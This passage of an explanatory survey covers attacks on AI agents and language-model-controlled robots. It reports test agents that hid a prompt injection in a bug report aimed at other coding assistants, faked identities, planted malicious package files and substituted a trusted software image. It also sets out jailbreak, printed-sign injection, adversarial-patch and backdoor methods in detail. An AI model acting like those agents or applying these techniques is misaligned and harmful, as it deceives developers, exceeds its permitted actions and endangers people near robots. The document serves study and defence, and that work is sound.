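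Part of the attack targeted other AI assistants. The agent filed a bug report on another project by the same developer and hid a prompt injection in it. The injection was invisible to people viewing the page but readable by a coding agent in the underlying text. According to Gooding, it contained instructions, addressed by name to the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, to download and run a script. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as describing a plan "to compromise other coding agents". AISI states that the most serious attempts failed and that it found no resulting real-world harm.

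Another run had more technical success. Gooding reports that Mythos 5 placed malicious package files where Dependabot, GitHub's automatic tool for updating packages, would process them. The code ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers, which are isolated environments for running software. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped the containers.

People disagree about how far the models were at fault. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read AISI's instructions to the agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes without breaking any rules. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, partly because it was not clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. AISI doubts that this mistake fully explains the behaviour,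 since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the information they needed. Clearer rules might have prevented the attack, but the incident shows that the models' safety training did not reliably make up for the missing rules. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour.

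An injection in a bug report or a proposed change can be dangerous because many software projects let coding agents handle such material automatically. In September 2026, *GitInject* (2026) searched GitHub for files that set up automated tasks. About 30,300 of them referred to Claude Code's tool for such tasks, 2,200 to Codex's and 1,600 to Google's. The search does not show how many of these projects are vulnerable. The paper also describes an attack in which a stranger proposes a change that includes a configuration file, and the agent loads the file as trusted guidance for the project. The agent may then leak credentials or overlook a bug. If the leaked credentials allow publishing the project's package, an attacker could do what TeamPCP did to LiteLLM.

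### The substituted software image

OpenAI's agents targeted a later link, the internal store from which the company's research computers fetch software. On 9 July 2026, during the same tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an agent began trying to replace a software image, which is a program bundled with everything needed to run it. It eventually got the store to save an image of its choosing under a trusted image's name. The agent was trying to make the target computer in its exercise load this image, which would have let it run any command there and complete its task.

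OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked, but found no evidence that any other workload had fetched or run the image. If another computer had requested the trusted image by name, it could have received the agent's version and run it automatically. A fleet of robots that fetched its updates by name from a single store would have the same weakness. A computer that requests an image by its fingerprint can reject a substitute, because the substitute's contents won't match the fingerprint.

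## Do jailbreaks and injected instructions work on robots?

Researchers have used both jailbreaks and injected instructions to make robots controlled by language models act against their owners' wishes. The best-known attack, a jailbreak called RoboPAIR, worked in every trial, but it was tried only 35 times on each of three systems, and the models in those systems are now old. Instructions injected through printed notes have had more mixed results. Some worked nearly every time and others never did.

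### From harmful text to harmful movement

A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model writes something forbidden, but an attacker targeting a robot needs a plan that the robot can carry out. The planner usually controls the robot through a fixed list of functions, such as driving to a point on a map, raising the arm or taking a photograph. The robot doesn't move if the planner writes a story about a dangerous robot or calls a function that doesn't exist.

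Robots are easier targets in another respect. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful text, such as instructions for building a bomb. Those instructions are harmful wherever they appear, but whether a movement is harmful depends on the situation. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way. The hospital robot's planner might refuse an order to hit a nurse but accept an order to extend its arm, without checking whether a nurse is standing there.

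A model's refusal is weak evidence that the robot it controls is safe. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier attack, BadRobot, which drew attention to the mismatch between what a model refuses in words and what it does. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes another attack, Blindfold, in which harmless-sounding language can hide an unsafe physical effect.

### RoboPAIR

Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR as the first automated jailbreak designed for robots. It adapts PAIR, an earlier jailbreak method that uses a loop of attacker, target and judge. PAIR often got robots' planners to produce explanations instead of actions. When the planners did produce code, it often called functions the robot lacked.

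RoboPAIR gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions, and tells the judge to consider the code in each answer. It adds a syntax checker, another model that scores whether the robot could run that code. The loop stops when the judge and the syntax checker both give high enough scores, or after ten rounds. GPT-4 served as the attacker, the judge and the syntax checker.

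The researchers chose three targets that gave them different levels of access:

- Dolphins is an open driving model from Nvidia, so they had its weights and everything else about it. They showed it short traffic videos and asked for dangerous driving plans.
- The Clearpath Jackal is a wheeled research robot, here with GPT-4o as its planner. They knew the planner's instructions and the system's design, but the planner could not bypass its list of functions or alter the conventional control software.
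- The Unitree Go2 is a commercial robot dog that passed voice commands to GPT-3.5. They could only talk to it.

Robey and colleagues tested seven harmful tasks on each target, with five trials of each. The tasks for the Jackal and the Go2 included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area and colliding with a person. The researchers compared RoboPAIR with four other ways of requesting the tasks, and two human experts checked the results.

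| Successes in 35 trials | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeated request with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template written by a person | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The success rate is the share of trials that succeeded, but success was defined differently for each system. The Go2 had to carry out the movement, while Dolphins only had to write a plan, with no car involved. Choi writes in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that researchers could manipulate self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians, which goes beyond what this test showed.

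A perfect score in 35 trials also leaves some uncertainty. If the trials were independent, a method with a true success rate of 92% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Five trials of one task are closer to repeats than to new tests, however. Counting only the seven tasks, even a method that worked on 65% of all harmful tasks would have about the same chance:

$$0.92^{35} \approx 0.05 \qquad 0.65^{7} \approx 0.05$$

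Judging by the table, an AI attacker also seems to have been hardly necessary. After a refusal, the researchers asked again with some of the details left out. For example, instead of asking the robot dog to deliver a bomb, they asked it only to walk and sit down, the movements needed for the delivery. This worked in 101 of 105 trials. A robot dog that refused to walk and sit down would be useless, but the earlier request was still in the conversation, which gave the planner a reason to refuse. Robey and colleagues also ask whether automated attacks are needed against robots that comply so easily.

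RoboPAIR refined its prompts on a stand-in for the Go2 robot dog, a GPT model given the dog's own standing instructions. The researchers had obtained these instructions by asking the dog for them. They then read the finished prompts aloud through the dog's phone app. The prompts succeeded in all 35 trials whether the stand-in was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The planner could also switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, because that was one of the functions it could call. In the collision task, this was enough to make the dog walk into whatever was in its path. Obstacle avoidance is not an independent safety stop if the planner can disable it.

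### A note on the table

An attacker using RoboPAIR has to be able to give the robot commands, but one using prompt injection may only need to leave a piece of paper with instructions on it where the robot will see it.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table in front of a robot arm and photographed the scene from above. The arm's job was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers asked three models that accept images to produce a plan from each photograph and an operator's command. The arm never carried out the plans, so the results apply only to planning.

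The researchers wrote 20 notes and tried each with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command. They also included a harmless control note and repeated everything ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to produce. The control note never had that effect.

| Share of attack trials | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
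|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Attack succeeded | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Succeeded despite a warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Succeeded despite a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Succeeded with text in the image covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Almost every hijacked plan came with an explanation that mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore split the success rate into two parts, how often a model brings up the note and how often it then obeys:

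$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{mention})$$

GPT-4o brought up the note in 35.1% of cases and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, so it obeyed about 27% of the time overall. Gemini brought up the note more often but obeyed it in only 56.4% of the cases where it did so. For Qwen, that figure was 20.7%. GPT-4o resisted mostly because it overlooked the note, which is fragile protection, since a larger or better-placed note might get more attention.

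Success rates for individual notes often differed widely from the averages. Plain labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked on any model. Notes posing as orders from an operator, a system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and some of them worked every time. One note telling the robot to move a different item worked in every trial on Gemini under two of the commands, but never on the other two models. An attacker who can test notes on the same model beforehand can choose one that works and print it.

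For the same reason, the 5,670 trials are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The researchers set the randomness of the answers to zero, so the ten repeats of a trial were often nearly identical, and the table's arrangement made little difference.

GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes that proposed a new rule never worked when the operator only asked for fruit in the blue basket. When the command included a general rule, these notes worked in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, perhaps because there was then a rule for them to replace.

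All three defences helped, but nobody tested them against notes rewritten to get around them. Even with the warning to ignore any text in the scene, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time under the most detailed command. Covering the text stopped every attack, but it would also keep a hospital robot from reading the labels that distinguish saline from other fluids in similar bags.

### Signs written by an AI, and signs that give no orders

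*CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", writes such signs automatically. It searches for effective wording, builds a dictionary of prompts and guides an attacking model to generate the text. The Brighter Side of News' *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots* reports success rates of up to 95.5% for drones tracking an object, 81.8% for driverless vehicles and 68.1% for drones choosing where to land. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model small enough to run on a robot. These rates are the best for each task, so they can't be compared directly with Samarakoon's averages.

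*CHAI* tested the attack in simulators, on real driving footage, and with printed signs placed in front of a small robotic car in a university building. In the car tests, which included different lighting, the car had to read the sign while driving and then act on it, which Samarakoon's photographs did not require. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) says the attack does not require hacking the robot's software.

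VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, has shown a similar attack on stage. According to iThome's June 2026 news report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, the company had trained a robot dog's vision-language-action model to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and take a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer. When a researcher placed a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. VicOne had taught the dog both responses, so the flyer only had to trigger the wrong one, which is much easier than getting a robot to attack when its training includes no such action.

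Written words can also mislead a robot without giving it an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an attack in which a visitor leaves stickers printed with the name of a common object, such as "cup", around a house. The robot's vision software compares parts of the camera image with the name of the object it is looking for. A sticker with that name can match so strongly that the software applies the name to whatever is next to the sticker, and the robot delivers the wrong thing. Telling the planner to ignore written instructions would not help, because the sticker doesn't contain any.

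### From a sign to a changed plan

The notice on the hospital's stockroom door, which redirects the nurse's saline to the loading dock, could fail as an attack at any of these points:

1. The camera has to capture the words legibly. The robot might pass at a bad angle, or a trolley might block the view.
2. The words have to reach the planner. Some planners receive only a map and a list of objects, and a filter might cover any text in the image.
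3. The planner has to take the notice into account. In Samarakoon's tests, GPT-4o mentioned the note in about a third of trials.
4. The planner has to treat the notice as an order. The nurse's simple request helps here, because notices that only proposed a new rule failed against simple requests. The notice would be more dangerous if it claimed to come from the hospital's safety office, or if the robot's standing instructions included a general rule about where saline goes.
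5. The robot has to be able to carry out the new plan. If its map has no loading dock, or if it may not leave the floor, the attack ends there. RoboPAIR's attacker had a list of the robot's functions, but a stranger with a marker pen may have to guess.
6. Any separate check has to miss the change. A second look at the plan reduced GPT-4o's hijacked plans from 27.0% to 4.1%, so about 15% got through. RoboGuard, which tests a robot's plan against safety rules before it moves, also works at this point.
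7. The robot has to finish the trip before the nurse notices that the saline is late and calls it back.

A check that looks only for dangerous movements would miss this attack, because driving to the loading dock is safe. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" in its title. To catch it, the check has to compare the drive with what the nurse asked for. Checks also take time, and Liu and colleagues note that robots' defences have strict time limits. A one-second delay matters much more while the arm is moving than before the robot sets off.

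### Speech and QR codes

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the team BT6 demonstrated what it called kinetic prompt injection on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the dog ran on versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER. The attackers used only the dog's standard camera and microphone.

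In one demonstration, phrases spoken near the robot dog became part of the model's context and could make the dog behave more aggressively. In another, the dog read a QR code with instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. People can't read a QR code, so a bystander would be less likely to object to it than to a printed order. But the attack works only if software decodes the QR code and passes the contents to the model as text it may act on.

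BT6 distinguishes three kinds of failure. In the first, a stranger's instruction makes the robot move in a way that violates its task or safety rules. In the second, the robot takes commands from the attacker instead of the operator. In the third, something the robot took in earlier makes it ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The third is especially worrying because an operator who notices the problem may be unable to correct it by speaking to the robot.

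The team compared the dog's behaviour before, during and after the spoken attack, which makes it less likely that the change was a coincidence. Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, so the demonstration is evidence that the attack can work with a model made for robots, but not of how often it works. Antipov also reports no test of a defence. BT6 also found that the dog's firmware contained a skill named for attacking people and a command for disabling obstacle avoidance, the same weakness that Robey and colleagues had exploited two years earlier.

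An injected instruction can also give an attacker access to the robot's computer. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own code with full administrative rights. An attacker with those rights no longer has to get commands past the planner.

Other attackers may only want the robot to stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* describes an attack that plays phrases of at most five tokens that sound like safety warnings. The robot halts because its model responds to the warning as its safety training intended, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. The tests covered four models and seven defences based on the wording of the prompt. Such defences involved a trade-off, because a robot that ignores warnings that could be fake may also ignore real ones. Stopping is usually safer than moving, but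 not if a patient is waiting for what the robot is carrying.

### One planner, several robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested whether an injection aimed at one robot could affect its teammates. The robots and their household were simulated in AI2-THOR. GPT-4o-mini directed all the robots, which had 30 steps to finish a kitchen task such as putting food in the fridge. The researchers put the injections either in the task description or in a robot's observations, as if the robot had read the text on a notice. The text always arrived complete and legible, so a real notice would probably work less well.

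When an attacker wanted a single robot to break a mug and an egg, five kinds of wording had success rates ranging from 10% to 65%, with ten runs of each. The success rate is the share of the attacker's intended actions that the robot completed, so a robot that broke the mug but never found the egg scored 50%.

Longer attacks were harder to carry out through a notice. Three of the wordings succeeded 63% of the time on average when the goal was to break the two objects, but only 15% when the robot had to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. When the researchers put the same order in the task description, the average for the microwave goal was 45%. A notice reached only the part of the system that chose the next action, while the task description also reached the part that divided the job into steps.

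In teams of two, the simulator calls the robots Alice and Bob. When only Alice's observations contained the injection, Bob took part in the attack in all five runs, but when only Bob's contained it, Alice never took part. With three robots, an injection in Alice's observations affected each of the other two in 60% of runs, while an injection in the last robot's observations affected neither of its teammates. These samples are so small that a true rate of 55% would produce five successes in five runs about one time in 20.

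A single call to the model contained both robots' observations and returned an action for each, so the model controlling Bob received the injection directly. The robots did not persuade each other, and nothing copied itself as a worm would.

Nagaraja and colleagues argue that the pattern is one-way because the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it encounters an injection in Bob's observations. That doesn't fit the system they describe, in which the model receives all the observations before it writes any action. More likely, the model gives extra jobs to the robots it lists later. When both robots' observations contained the injection, Bob attempted the attacker's actions an average of 7.2 times and Alice 2.4 times. Swapping the order in which the model writes the actions, but not the order of the observations, would test this.

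Using separate model calls for each robot made the attack less successful but did not eliminate it. The attacker's text or its effects might have spread through the memory and list of subtasks that the robots still shared.

The attacks on teams could also be hard to notice. In 13 of 30 runs, the robots carried out the attack and still finished their assigned task. A supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have found nothing wrong.

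### Who wrote the attacks, and do newer models resist them?

AI models wrote RoboPAIR's prompts and the text of *CHAI*'s signs. People designed the notes on Samarakoon's table, the injections in Nagaraja's kitchen and the stage demonstrations. So far, AI attackers have mostly been a convenience, since a fixed template written by a person worked in 94 of RoboPAIR's 105 trials. They may matter more against resistant models. Qwen's 5% failure rate was measured against 20 notes that nobody had optimised, and Kurakin's teams of agents showed how much persistence can achieve against a model that resists most single attempts.

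The robot experiments provide little evidence about whether newer models are safer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are all several generations old. Qwen3-VL-32B, the newest model in Samarakoon's tests, resisted attacks best, but it also came from a different company, so its age may not be the reason. Kurakin's results suggest that newer Gemini models are much harder to hijack through text, but it is uncertain whether that improvement carries over to signs and speech.

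A fair test would show the same signs to successive models from one company, on the same robot. The limited evidence on recent models suggests that the problem remains. BT6's attack worked on Gemini Robotics-ER in August 2026. In November, *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), an article tagged with Gemini, Claude and GPT-6, covered RoboSpoof, a test of five AI systems. Even the most cautious of the five was not fully protected against visual tricks.

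## Can the neural networks that see and move for a robot be attacked directly?

Yes, they can. In one simulated test, a patch pasted into the camera images cut a robot model's task success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, even though the researchers had made the patch using a different model. Much less evidence comes from real robot arms. Most of these attacks make the robot fail at its task rather than do something the attacker has chosen.

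### Changing the image

An adversarial image exploits the way a network turns pixels into numbers, unlike a printed notice, which can hijack a planner because the planner reads the words. A person looking at an adversarial image may see only faint noise or a coloured square.

At each step, a vision-language-action model $f$ takes a camera image $o$ and an instruction $l$ and outputs an action, such as moving the hand one centimetre to the left. An attacker who wants a different action $a^*$ looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that solves

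$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(o+\delta,\, l)-a^{*}\rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The expression on the left measures how far the model's action is from the one the attacker wants. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change, which keeps the altered image looking normal. A common method starts from the original image and calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on that distance. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and repeats.

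To use the result, the attacker has to alter the image after the camera captures it. A printed patch avoids this problem. The attacker can choose any pattern $P$ inside the patch but can't touch the rest of the image:

$$\tilde{o} = (1-M)\odot o + M\odot P$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because the robot moves, one pattern has to work in many images. The attacker therefore searches for a pattern that does well on average over many scenes and positions. Liu and colleagues point out that a physical attack must also withstand changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, as well as objects that block the view.

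Many patch attacks are untargeted, meaning they push the model's action away from the correct one without aiming for any particular $a^*$. An untargeted patch might make the hospital robot drop a bag of saline, but the attacker can't choose where the bag goes.

### Attacking without the weights

This gradient search is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's weights. A black-box attack works without them. A black-box attacker could show the robot thousands of images and record its movements, but someone would probably notice. It is usually more practical to develop the attack on a surrogate, a model with public weights, and hope that the attack transfers to the robot's model.

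An attack is most likely to transfer between two models when they are related. If a robot's maker fine-tuned a public model, an attacker who has never seen the robot's weights can still download the public model's.

### Why an error may grow or shrink

A wrong movement changes what the camera captures next. Suppose an attack pushes the robot's hand $b$ millimetres to one side at every step, and a share $r$ of the existing error remains after the robot has reacted to the new image. The error then follows

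$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + b$$

With $b = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, the robot keeps correcting itself, so the error never exceeds 4 mm. If the robot corrects nothing ($r = 1$), the hand is 40 mm off after 20 steps. If each error makes the next one slightly worse ($r = 1.1$), the hand is about 115 mm off after 20 steps, enough to miss a bag of saline.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the effect on a single image doesn't reliably predict the effect on a whole task. If the patch leaves the camera's view, $b$ falls to zero and the robot may recover. If the patch also corrupts the model's estimate of where the robot's hand is, the corrections may be wrong.

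### ANNIE

Unlike most attacks on image classifiers, which aim for one wrong label, an attack on a robot has no single wrong action to aim for. For example, the movement that brings a knife closer to a person changes as the knife and the person move. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second neural network, the "attack leader", to choose the attacker's action $a^*$ for each image. It takes the current camera images and the kind of harm the attacker wants, and outputs a direction and a strength. The gradient method then alters the image to push the output of the robot's model toward $a^*$.

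The researchers based their definition of harm on ISO/TS 15066, an international safety guideline for robots that work alongside people. A critical violation meant a sharp tool came too close to a person. Dangerous violations included moving an object too fast near someone, and risky ones were collisions with objects unrelated to the task. The attack success rate is the share of test runs that broke the relevant rule, so a successful attack in the critical category doesn't mean the knife touched anyone.

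In simulation, Huang and colleagues attacked two small models, ACT and Baku, on nine tasks with 20 test sequences for each. They report average success rates of 52% for critical violations, 67% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. But their results for the individual tasks average about 72%, 52% and 50%. The rates for single tasks ranged from 10% to 100%, so neither set of averages is a good guide to any particular task.

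Baku was easier to attack than ACT, with an average attack success rate of 66% compared with 50%, but its movements under attack were also more abrupt. A limit on acceleration might therefore catch some attacks on Baku. ACT's path under attack stayed close to its normal one, so an attack on it would be harder to notice.

The attacker doesn't have to alter every image. In one task, a version of the attack that altered about one image in three, mostly early in the movement, still succeeded every time. But the attack leader did poorly on tasks it hadn't trained on, and the researchers trained a separate one for each of the nine tasks.

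The hardware test used a real arm holding a knife, with ACT trained to cut an apple. Huang and colleagues applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed the results on the arm. In four of ten trials (40%), the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved closer. The paper's conclusion, however, refers to a success rate above 50% in simulation and the real world. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Because the movements were replayed, the arm wasn't responding to live camera images, so the test can't show whether the robot would have corrected the error or made it worse.

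An attacker would also need access to the robot's camera images. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with the camera, alter memory, or intercept the images on their way to a cloud service. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the researchers developed it on ACT itself, but only 10% of the time when they developed it on a substitute model, without ACT's weights. Pushing ACT in random directions also succeeded 10% of the time, so the transferred attack had little or no demonstrated advantage over chance.

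### Patches that transfer between models

Patches have transferred much better than this in simulation. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the public model OpenVLA-7B as their surrogate. They targeted its visual features, the numbers it calculates from an image before producing an action. Earlier patches were mostly designed to change the surrogate's final actions, which depend on details that other models may not share.

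They found that a simple linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in another model's features from the surrogate's. If $A$ is the matrix in that formula, a patch that changes the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ changes the target's by $\Delta g$, where

$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert - \varepsilon_E$$

Here $\varepsilon_E$ bounds the error in the formula, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale a change. A larger effect on the surrogate therefore guarantees a larger minimum effect on the target, unless $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero. The robot may still act correctly, because its model may ignore some changes in its features.

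The patch covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or about 5% of the area. Lu and colleagues tested it on models built from OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method. One model was trained on all four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator, and four others were each trained on one group.

| Share of simulated tasks completed | No patch | Best earlier patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|
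| Jointly trained model, patch from simulated data | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| Jointly trained model, patch from real-robot data | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| Four specialised models, patch from simulated data | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| Four specialised models, patch from real-robot data | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |

The 5.75% comes from the case most favourable to the attacker. The surrogate for that patch had trained on LIBERO's long tasks, so it shared some training data with the target as well as a parent model. With this patch in view, the model specialised for long tasks completed only 3% of them, while the other three specialised models completed 57% on average. Lu and colleagues call the results with real-robot data "physical", but the tasks they describe scoring were still in the LIBERO simulator. They also report that their patches transfer better than earlier ones to $\pi_0$,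 which has a different design and training data and which they consider the hardest case.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) exploits another weakness that models may share. To reach for an object, a vision-language-action model has to locate its own arm. Earlier patches often came to resemble parts of a robot arm, though they weren't designed to. *VLA-Hijack* deliberately makes the patch produce the features of an arm and weakens the model's response to the real one, so the model plans its movement from the wrong starting point.

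Across 12 target models, this patch caused an average failure rate of 63.68% in tests that went from real-robot data to simulated tasks. The failure rates for the earlier attacks in the comparison were about 43 to 45 percentage points lower. Fu and colleagues also found that a plain picture of a robot arm transferred better than several of the earlier optimised patches, so an attacker might get some effect just by putting up a photograph.

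The two groups disagree about what the arm-like patterns mean. Lu and colleagues think they show that a patch is too closely fitted to one robot, and their own patch avoids them. Fu and colleagues think the patterns are the best way to attack other models, because every such model must learn to recognise an arm. Both groups improved on earlier patches, so the models may share more than one weakness. Fu and colleagues don't list Lu's patch among their baselines, and comparing the two patches on the same target models would help to settle the question.

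*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports part of Fu's explanation. It reports that a patch optimised only to cause wrong actions added strong robot-like features to the image at the patch's location. The defence compares the arm's position in the camera image with its position according to the gauges in its joints. A patch on a shelf can't affect those gauges, so a mismatch is a useful warning. The check may be less useful against a patch that makes the robot misjudge where the bag of saline is without changing where the arm appears to be.

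None of the results here for transferred patches come from a printed patch in front of a real robot arm. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Inject Once Survive Later* that an earlier patch attack was easy to notice and failed to carry over to real settings with several camera views. Lu and colleagues vary their patch's position, skew and rotation during the search, which should help, but these variations don't reproduce poor printing or glare.

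### Training a backdoor

An attacker who can influence training doesn't need to find a weakness in the finished model. Training a backdoor means pursuing two goals at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),\,y^{*})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of model parameters the attacker can train, and $\ell$ measures the error in the model's output. The first term rewards the correct response $y$ to an ordinary input $x$. The second rewards the attacker's response $y^*$ to an input $x'$ that contains the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. A model that learns both responses will pass ordinary tests, like the poisoned language models described earlier.

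*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) used this method on planners. It targeted a robot whose main language model runs unchanged on a central server. The robot adds a soft prompt to each request. This prompt is a short list of numbers tuned on examples of the robot's work. The attacker poisons the examples or the tuning, so checking the main model's fingerprint would not reveal the attack.

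The researchers, at Binghamton University in New York, tested seven open language models with up to about eight billion weights. A trigger word in the request was supposed to make the plan include finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. The attack success rate was 97.3% to 100%, but this is the share of these steps that appeared, so a plan that stopped before the cut would still score two-thirds. At 97.3%, up to 8% of the plans could have lacked the cut. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans contained none of the harmful steps.

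The attackers also had to choose their trigger words carefully. With ten triggers picked by hand, unrelated words set off the attack in up to 71.6% of tests, which an owner would soon notice. With triggers found by an automatic search, the figure was at most 2.5%. The poisoned planners did ordinary work about as well as clean ones, completing 45% to 71% of tasks across five models in a household simulator, compared with 37% to 69% before the attack.

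Al Nahian and colleagues gave one demonstration on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked the arm to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often the attack succeeds.

DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reported on the work after the team presented it at a robotics conference. The article's subtitle, "One secret code word is all it takes," leaves out the hardest part, which is planting the backdoor. The word would do nothing to a robot without the backdoor. After planting it, the attacker must still get the word into a request.

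### A second model that checks the plan

The Binghamton group also developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a separate language model judges a plan before the robot carries it out. A plan can be harmful even if each step looks innocent alone. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, checks one action at a time, and records what each action changes.

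The researchers tested PROTEA on household plans into which they had inserted harmful behaviour, and compared it with a simpler check in which the judge received the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge model | Simple check: recall | Simple check: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
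|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simple check but raised more false alarms, because judging each step separately led the models to flag harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped other judges more. With the simple check, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and PROTEA raised all three rates substantially. Harmful plans are much rarer in a real home than in the test, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct there.

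The test didn't use plans from *MuTRAP*. A judge would probably catch an order to cut a hand, but all the judges had more trouble with plans to throw away something important, such as keys. The judge must also be free of backdoors, and it can't help with a robot that produces no written plan. Altaweel and colleagues had a real arm throw away a medicine container, which showed only that the arm could carry out a harmful plan. The demonstration didn't measure how often PROTEA would have stopped it.

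### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

A robot maker who downloads a poisoned model will usually fine-tune it, and this often removes a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues developed INFUSE, a method of hiding the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. To find these parts, they fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs actions. They then trained the backdoor only into the stable parts and used an everyday object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger.

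To test whether it lasted, they fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data, as a customer would:

| Model and setting, after clean fine-tuning | Tasks completed, no trigger | Tasks completed, trigger present | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO simulator | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO simulator | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, SimplerEnv simulator | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
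| OpenVLA-oft, real Franka arm | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The backdoor seems to last because of where it is placed. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 42.2% of the time when Zhou and colleagues had poisoned all parts of OpenVLA-7B, and 10.8% of the time when they had poisoned only the parts that fine-tuning changes most. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them did little to stop the attack, probably because the mug was still recognisable.

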